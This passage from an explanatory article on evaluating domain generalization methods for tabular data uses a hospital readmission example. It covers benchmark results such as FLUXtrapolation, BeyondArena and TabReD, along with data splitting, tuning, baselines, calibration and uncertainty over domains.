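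The researchers calculate the error separately for each site, or for each site and year in the first test, and report both the median and the 90th percentile. They also average the predictions over longer periods before measuring the error, which separates mistakes that cancel out over time from those that persist. A model that alternates hourly between five units too high and five too low has almost no error over a week, but a model that is always five units too high is still wrong by five. The table gives 90th-percentile errors for water loss in scaled units.

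| Method | Later years, hourly | Random sites, hourly | Warmest sites, hourly | Warmest sites, weekly | Warmest sites, site average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 6.7 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 6.5 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| CORAL | 6.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Group DRO | 6.6 | 7.8 | 10 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Linear regression | 8.1 | 8.6 | 10 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
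| MMD | 13 | 12 | 14 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Constant prediction | 13 | 14 | 16 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

Even with this many domains, none of the three specialized methods clearly beat ordinary training. Group DRO's result is the most surprising, because it trains for the worst domain and the table reports errors in the bad cases. It kept up with the others in later years and at random sites, but at the warmest sites its weekly and site-average errors were larger than those of a constant prediction. Its hourly errors apparently did not cancel out when averaged, the way random errors would. The worst training site may be cold or unusual, and guarding against it would not necessarily help in a warmer climate.

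MMD did badly in all three tests, perhaps because aligning features erased real differences between ecosystems. But CORAL also aligns features and matched the ordinary network, so the problem may be the type or strength of MMD's alignment more than aligning features in general.

The models also did poorly at predicting differences from one year to the next, which the hourly figures don't show. Fries and colleagues measured this at random new sites and found errors from 0.84 to 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the constant prediction. The models had learned the daily and seasonal cycles, which dominate the hourly error, but almost nothing about what makes one year different from another. A scientist studying droughts could therefore gain very little by choosing the model with the best hourly score.

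The methods also differed less in predicting the net exchange of carbon dioxide, which depends more on processes that the 13 inputs don't capture. For example, soil and the plants beneath the trees affect the flows, but data on them are incomplete or missing worldwide. Better measurements might help more here than another training method, as with the missing data on job security in the loan example.

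## Designing an evaluation that matches the application

None of the published results come from a hospital like the group's sixth, but the group can use its existing records to simulate the opening of a new hospital. It has to identify what will be new when the model goes into use, split the data and tune the models to reflect that, and choose baselines and measures. Then it can estimate how uncertain the result is and choose a model.

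The best evidence on how much these choices matter for tables comes from BeyondArena, a benchmark that Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond IID*. They examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142. Most of the others were duplicates, did not represent a real application or did not come from a prediction task. They based each dataset's split on how someone would use the predictions, choosing a random split for 103 datasets, a temporal split for 21 and a grouped split for 18. They compared 11 models, including boosted trees, neural networks and three tabular foundation models, which are pretrained models such as TabPFN that take a new table's training rows as input and need no further training. None of the 11 is a domain generalization method, so BeyondArena can show how to run such a test but not how well IRM or CORAL would perform on it.

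### State what will be new at deployment

Purucker and colleagues give the example of two analysts, Alice and Bob, who have the same table of transactions. Alice wants to find past fraud for investigators to follow up. A random split matches her task, because the transactions she has to classify come from the same period as the labeled ones. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens. His model will only be used on transactions later than its training data, so he needs a temporal split. If he used a random split, he would train on some transactions later than the ones he tests on, and would overestimate any model that exploits this. Alice would underestimate her model with a temporal split, because the test would include a change over time that her task doesn't involve. A third analyst, whose company is about to sign up new shops, would need a grouped split that holds out whole shops.

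The right split therefore depends on the use as well as the data. BeyondArena uses a random split for a table of hospital readmissions among diabetic patients, while TableShift splits the same records by admission source. Neither holds out a hospital, so a good result on either version is little evidence of how a method would perform on the hospital group's problem.

The group could describe its case in one sentence: "The model will train on records from five hospitals up to the end of this year, and at discharge it will predict readmission for patients of a sixth hospital next year." Both the hospital and the year are new to the model. The words "at discharge" rule out any column that staff fill in later, such as a final billing code. Purucker and colleagues likewise removed from their temporal datasets any columns that would not have been available at the time of prediction.

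Whether the patients are new depends on where the sixth hospital is. If it is in another city, almost all of them will be new, but if it is near the fifth hospital, some will already have records in the training data, and a test that excludes them would be slightly too hard.

### Split the data the same way

The group can hold out each of its five hospitals in turn and train on the other four. To make the year new as well, it can train only on records up to the end of 2024 and test on the held-out hospital's records from 2025. The other four hospitals' 2025 records go unused, so the test may slightly underestimate the performance of the final model, which will train on all the data. But the test needs both a new hospital and a new year to cover differences between hospitals as well as changes over time.

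Purucker and colleagues tested the effect of an unsuitable split by splitting two of their grouped datasets at random. In the first, musk, the task is to predict whether a molecule smells of musk, and each molecule has many rows, one for each shape it can take. In the second, the task is to predict how long programs take to solve logic problems. They compared the rankings of models under the two splits with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings. Without ties, the share of pairs of models that switch order is (1 − tau)/2. Tau was 0.60 for musk, so about a fifth of the pairs switched order, and 0.49 for the logic problems, where about a quarter did. With the random split of musk, almost every model had an error of zero, presumably because it had trained on the same molecules in other shapes. The experiment used only six of the models and two datasets picked as examples, so it shows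 that the distortion can be large but not how common it is.

Leaks change how models rank because some models benefit from them more than others. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) checked 100 datasets from popular tabular benchmarks and found leaks in 11. One, on the phases of hand gestures, comes from seven videos of three people, and studies usually split its rows at random. Another is used to predict how many comments a Facebook post will receive, and has several rows for the same post at different times. A model that predicts by looking up similar training rows benefited greatly from this leak, because it could find the same post in the training data.

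Hospital records can leak test labels into the training data. Suppose a patient goes home in March and is readmitted in April. The April record shows that the March stay was followed by a readmission, and it may also list one earlier admission. If the April record is in the training data and the March record is in the test data, a model can match the two by age, postcode and diagnosis, even without the patient number. All of a patient's records therefore have to be in either the training data or the test data, not split between them.

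The identifier can also do harm if it remains as a column. A hospital code lets the model learn a separate rule for each hospital in the training data, and these rules are useless at a new hospital. Where each row of a group has its own label, as in the readmission records, Purucker and colleagues deleted the group's identifier before training. When they ranked seven models with and without the identifier, tau between the two rankings was 0.43, meaning that six of the 21 pairs switched order. Most models did better without the identifier, but TabPFN-2.6, a foundation model, did better when the researchers skipped their preparation of grouped data.

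For data that change over time, Rubachev and colleagues built TabReD, a collection of eight large industrial datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, insurance and food delivery. They compared four models on three temporal splits and three random splits of the same size. Scores on the temporal splits varied more between repetitions, and the ranking of the models changed. On most of the datasets, XGBoost's lead over neural networks was smaller on the temporal splits, possibly because boosted trees had used information from neighbouring dates in the random splits. This check is often impossible to repeat on older benchmarks. Rubachev and colleagues judged that 53 of the usable datasets could drift over time, but only 15 came with the dates needed for a temporal split.

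### Tune by the same kind of split

The group needs a separate split within the training data to tune hyperparameters. When testing on hospital 5, it can apply DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out rule to hospitals 1 to 4. Each setting then takes four models per test hospital, or 20 across all five. With 25 settings, the whole test takes 500 models, plus five final ones. To build the model for the sixth hospital, the group would repeat the tuning once on all five hospitals, then train on all of them. The test therefore measures the whole procedure, including the tuning, rather than one particular model.

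Picking the setting that does best on the test hospital would save this work, but it would overstate the method's accuracy. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and each measured accuracy has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the 20 will then appear about 3.7 points better than it is, because the largest of 20 normal draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Models tested on the same patients share some of their error, so the real bias would be smaller, but it could easily exceed the differences between most published methods. The bias also favours methods with more settings to try.

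Purucker and colleagues tested whether the inner split has to match the outer one. They tuned three kinds of model on the grouped and temporal datasets, once with matching inner splits and once with random ones. Matching splits gave better results on average. The improvement was clear for LightGBM and linear models, but a method based on randomized trees hardly changed. The ranking stayed almost the same, so the mismatch reduced accuracy more than it distorted the comparison.

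For temporal data, results also depend on how the earlier data are divided between training and validation. Cai and Ye changed only this division in TabReD and kept the test data in the future. The original division trained on the oldest records and validated on the most recent ones. A random division improved performance by an average of 2.17 percent across 11 models, even though it ignored time order. Cai and Ye attribute most of the gain to including the newest records, which are most like the future, in the training data. But the random division also made results much less stable, raising the standard deviation between runs by an average of 154 percent. Cai and Ye's own division, which trains on the newest records and validates on older ones, improved performance by 2.18 percent and raised the standard deviation by only 17 percent.

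This shows that reserving the newest data for validation has a disadvantage, not that random splits are fine for tuning. The group could avoid the disadvantage by choosing hyperparameters on a temporal split and then training again on all the data. Purucker and colleagues point out that this leaves no validation data to decide when to stop training, so the number of training steps has to come from the earlier runs.

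The choice of tuning data matters more as the dataset grows. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, trained models on between 10,000 and about ten million rows from each of eight datasets, seven of them with temporal splits. At smaller sizes, it usually made little difference whether they tuned on data like the training data or on data closer to the test data. From around a million rows, tuning on data like the training data could hurt test performance. On weather, flight delay and cooking time data, neural networks tuned this way kept improving on such data while getting worse on the later test data. LightGBM was less affected. A group with 100,000 patient records is probably below the size at which this matters, though the experiments provide little evidence about new hospitals because they mostly concern changes over time.

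### Choose baselines that are hard to beat

A domain generalization method should beat both the same kind of model with ordinary training and anything else the team could do with the same time and money.

Tuned boosted trees are the first baseline to include because they take little compute and do well in nearly every comparison. On TabReD, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost were among the best models, along with neural networks that use a special encoding of numerical columns. On one BeyondArena scale, where 0 is the best result for a dataset and 1 the worst, LightGBM averaged 0.34 with default settings, 0.20 after tuning, and 0.18 when the researchers also combined several tuned versions. A new method that beats default LightGBM may have won only because it was tuned more.

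The next baseline is a current tabular foundation model, which is easy to run because it needs no tuning. In BeyondArena, at least one of the three foundation models matched or beat every other model on about 70 percent of the datasets. Purucker and colleagues also examined which dataset properties went with a worse rank for the best foundation model, out of 28 entries. Only two were significant when they considered all the properties together. The rank was 8.0 places worse on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows and 5.9 places worse on those with grouped splits. Size may explain why temporal splits had also seemed to matter, since 57 percent of the temporal datasets were large, compared with 8 percent of the others.

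The hospital group has a grouped problem, so it should not assume that a foundation model will keep its usual lead. The evidence for this is limited, because there were only 18 grouped datasets, and only 5.1 percent of the differences between pairs of entries on them were statistically significant, compared with 75.5 percent on the datasets with random splits. The way the grouped data was prepared also put TabPFN-2.6 at a disadvantage. Several of the researchers build these models, and some work for Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN. This is a reason for some caution about the good results on small tables, but less so about the poor results on grouped ones, which go against the researchers' interests. The models are also changing quickly. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko found that TabPFN 3.5 and NVIDIA's Kumo models gained more consistently from additional data than TabPFN 3 and TabICLv2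 did, so a test against last year's version may no longer be fair.

When the shift comes from the passage of time, the obvious alternative is to retrain on recent data, which requires new labels but no new method. Cai and Ye estimated that moving the training data closer to the test period, without changing the validation or test data, improved three models by 1.62 percent on average. Giving recent data a larger role at the end of training may not be enough. On TabReD, Rubachev and colleagues adjusted the last layer of a trained network on the most recent 20 percent of the training data, but the adjusted network did no better than the original. CORAL, with nine consecutive periods as the domains, did no better either.

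The last baseline is an ordinary model trained with a few hundred added labels from the new domain. Such labels helped in the move from California to Puerto Rico. Domain generalization does not allow them, but the group will have them soon after the sixth hospital opens. The group can simulate this by moving 250 patients from the held-out hospital into the training data and testing all methods on the rest. If the 250 labels help more than the specialized method does, the method is useful only for the first few weeks after the hospital opens.

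How to use such labels is still an open question. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko gave two kinds of model between 5,000 and 40,000 rows that resembled the test data. TabPFN 3.5 used these rows as additional training data and improved greatly when it had few older rows, but got worse again as the number of older rows grew. A neural network that used them only to choose its settings was more stable but barely improved with more of them. A few hundred labels among 100,000 old records could therefore have little effect unless the model gives them extra weight.

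### A test for methods that anticipate drift

Methods that try to predict how the data will change need a test that keeps the time periods in order. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) pretrained a version of TabPFN to make such predictions in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*. They generated each synthetic table from a causal model and used a second causal model to change the first one's parameters over time, so that the network would learn to recognize a drift and continue it.

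Their benchmark has 18 datasets, each divided into ordered periods. For each dataset, they choose up to five cut-off points. At each one, they train on all the earlier periods and test on all the later ones, which gives 78 splits. Using several cut-off points is better than using one, because a single point could fall just before or after an unusual event.

Shah and Burghardt (2026) used the same protocol to test *NOMADD*, which needs less computation. NOMADD fits one model to all the training periods together and another to each period, then measures how the separate models' parameters move away from those of the common model. It extends this movement into the future, damping it so that a short trend does not continue forever. It can also leave the common model unchanged if the extension would not have helped within the training periods.

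Each model was compared with the same model without the extension, so any gain comes from the extension. Simple models benefited most. NOMADD raised the average AUROC by 0.030 for logistic regression, 0.028 for XGBoost, 0.015 for a small neural network and 0.005 for TabPFN.

The comparison with Drift-Resilient TabPFN depends on which datasets are in the average.

| Method | All 18 datasets | 15 real datasets |
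|---|---|---|
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.817 | 0.802 |
| Ordinary TabPFN | – | 0.800 |
| Best version of NOMADD | 0.798 | 0.795 |

The other three datasets are artificial streams from the same families of data used to pretrain Drift-Resilient TabPFN. The averages imply that Drift-Resilient TabPFN scored about 0.89 on them and NOMADD about 0.81. On the real datasets, pretraining on drift raised the score by only 0.002 over ordinary TabPFN, and Drift-Resilient TabPFN did not differ significantly from NOMADD. The right-hand column is the relevant one for someone with real records, and it shows that a model with no special treatment of drift does about as well as either method.

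### Use existing benchmarks to make a shortlist

The group can't test every published method on its own records, so it needs a way to choose a few candidates. The table compares how the main benchmarks can help with that choice.

| Benchmark | Data | Kind of shift | Domains | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed | Images | Mostly X-shift; Y\|X-shift in Colored MNIST | 3 to 6 per dataset | Whether a method beats ERM under equal tuning | Effects without image augmentation and pretraining |
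| WILDS, text tasks | Reviews, comments | New customers; known groups of comments | Many customers; 16 groups | Accuracy for badly served customers and groups | Accuracy on an unseen platform |
| BOSS | Text | New sources, chosen to be hard | 1 for training, 3 for testing per task | Robustness of fine-tuned language models | Methods that need several training domains |
| TableShift | Tables | Mixed | Several training domains in 10 of 15 tasks | Domain generalization methods against boosted trees | Typical size of shifts, since tasks were kept only if accuracy fell |
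| Wild-Tab | Ship and weather tables | Later dates, new conditions | Bands of time and weather, 3 datasets | Methods compared on the same network | Results for patients or customers |
| WhyShift | Census, taxi and accident tables | Mostly Y\|X-shift | Usually 1 for training, 1 for testing | How methods do when the relation to the outcome changes | IRM, CORAL and similar methods |
| WOODS, sensor tasks | Brain waves, motion | New people, machines and devices | 3 to 5 per task | Whether image results hold for signals | Small differences, with so few domains |
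| FLUXtrapolation | Ecosystem measurements | New sites, warmer climate, later years | 207 sites | Errors at the worst sites | Results where people decide what to measure |
| TabReD | Industrial tables | Gradual change over time | Ordered by date, 8 datasets | Which models cope with drift | New hospitals or shops; medical data |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN's benchmark | Mostly small tables | Change over time | Ordered periods, 18 datasets | Whether a method can anticipate drift | Unordered domains |
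| BeyondArena | Tables | None, time or new groups | Varies; 18 grouped datasets | Which ordinary models to use as baselines | Any domain generalization method |

No row matches the hospital group's case exactly. TableShift comes closest in the methods it covers, FLUXtrapolation in holding out whole sites, and BeyondArena in its choice of splits. A method that did worse than ERM in both TableShift and WOODS is a poor candidate. If a method has beaten ERM only on DomainBed, it hasn't yet been shown to work on non-image data. The group might reasonably test two or three specialized methods itself, alongside the four baselines.

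### Choose measures that fit the decision

An average over hospitals can hide a bad result at one of them. Suppose model A is 84 percent accurate at every hospital, and model B is 90, 90, 88, 86 and 70 percent accurate at five hospitals. Model B has the higher average, 84.8 percent, but is 14 points worse at the fifth hospital. If the average counts every patient equally and the fifth hospital is small, model B's lead looks even larger. The group should list the result for each hospital as well as the average. This problem occurs in Shah and Burghardt's results, where adding NOMADD to the small neural network raised its average AUROC but lowered it from 0.787 to 0.729 on house prices in Ames, Iowa.

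Interpreting the lowest score takes some care, because a small hospital can come last by chance. With 200 patients and a true accuracy of 84 percent, the standard error is 2.6 points, so chance could easily produce a score of 80 percent but is very unlikely to produce one of 70 percent.

AUROC and accuracy also don't measure whether the predicted risks are right. Suppose nurses call every patient with a predicted risk of at least 20 percent, and at the sixth hospital each patient's odds of readmission are 1.5 times what the model predicts. The order of the patients is unchanged, so AUROC there is the same as if the risks were correct. But patients with a predicted risk between 14.3 and 20 percent have a true risk above 20 percent and get no call. For example, a patient with a predicted risk of 16 percent has a true risk of 22 percent.

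The group can check for this by comparing predicted and actual readmission rates at each held-out hospital, first overall and then within bands of predicted risk. A score such as log loss, which penalizes wrong probabilities, is useful for comparing models. BeyondArena uses log loss only for tasks with more than two classes. Purucker and colleagues recalibrated the predictions on these tasks by adjusting the probabilities after training. Most models improved, especially the tree-based ones, but RealMLP and TabPFN-2.6 got worse. Some differences in log loss therefore come from poor calibration that is easy to correct, so it is fairer to compare models after recalibrating them on validation data.

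Recalibrating a model on the five known hospitals corrects general overconfidence, but it doesn't correct for a risk that is higher only at the sixth. Correcting for that requires labels from the sixth hospital. If 20 percent of its patients return, the first 250 outcomes are enough to detect that a model predicting 12 percent on average underestimates the risk.

### Estimate uncertainty over domains

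Suppose the group has done all this, and a specialized method changes accuracy at the five held-out hospitals by +4, +3, −1, +1 and −1 points compared with tuned boosted trees. The mean gain is 1.2 points. The variance of the five gains is

(2.8² + 1.8² + 2.2² + 0.2² + 2.2²) / 4 = 5.2,

so the standard error of the mean is √(5.2/5), or 1.02 points. For five values, the t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.78, and the 95 percent interval is

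1.2 ± 2.78 · 1.02, or about −1.6 to 4.0 points.

The data are therefore compatible with the method doing some harm on average or helping a great deal. The calculation uses only the five gains, so the same gains would give the same interval however many patients each hospital had. More patients would reduce the chance variation within each hospital, but not the real differences between hospitals.

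Treating the patients as the sample would measure uncertainty about the gain for new patients at the same five hospitals, which is not what the group wants to know. It would also make the gain look certain. With 2,000 patients at each hospital, and exactly one method right for 10 percent of them, the standard error of the gain over all 10,000 patients is about 0.3 points, and the interval would be 0.6 to 1.8.

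Even the wider interval is about the average over many hospitals like these five. The group is opening one hospital, and the gain there could differ from the average as much as the five gains do. The 95 percent range for a single new hospital is

1.2 ± 2.78 · √(5.2 · (1 + 1/5)), or about −5.7 to 8.1 points.

All of this assumes that the sixth hospital resembles the other five and that the gains roughly follow a normal distribution, which five values are too few to check. The gains also aren't fully independent, because any two training sets share three hospitals. The intervals are best read as rough minimum estimates of the uncertainty.

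Repeating the training with different random seeds doesn't help much. Ten seeds at five hospitals produce 50 differences, but the group should average the ten at each hospital and analyse the five averages. More hospitals would help, though it would take 17 for the interval to exclude zero if the mean and spread stayed the same. With five, even a method that did better at every hospital would not pass a simple sign test at the 5 percent level, because if two methods were equally good, one or the other would still do better at all five hospitals in one case out of 16.

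### Decide

The group should write down its decision rule before it sees the results, because with several methods, hospitals and measures, some result will look good. For example, it might adopt a specialized method if the mean gain is at least one point, no hospital loses more than two points, and the predicted risks are at least as accurate as those of the boosted trees. The method in the example would meet the first two conditions, with a mean gain of 1.2 points and a largest loss of 1 point.

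A stricter rule would also require the interval to exclude zero, but with five hospitals it would reject nearly every method with a modest real benefit. Whether that is sensible depends on the consequences of a mistake. If the two models are equally easy to run, the one with the higher mean is the better guess, even though the evidence is weak. If the specialized method needs new software, more computing power and someone who understands its penalty term, an uncertain gain of 1.2 points is hardly worth the effort. The group might do better to find out why the method lost accuracy at two of the hospitals, or to record a column it suspects is missing.

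The group can also put off part of the decision by opening the sixth hospital with the boosted trees in use, running the specialized method without acting on its predictions, and comparing the two as outcomes arrive. This comparison concerns only that hospital, so its precision depends on the number of patients. If the methods again disagree for 10 percent of patients, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 2.0 points after 250 patients and 0.6 points after 2,500. At a hospital that discharges 200 patients a month, a gain or loss of five points would show within the first few months, but a difference of one or two points would take a year or more to detect.
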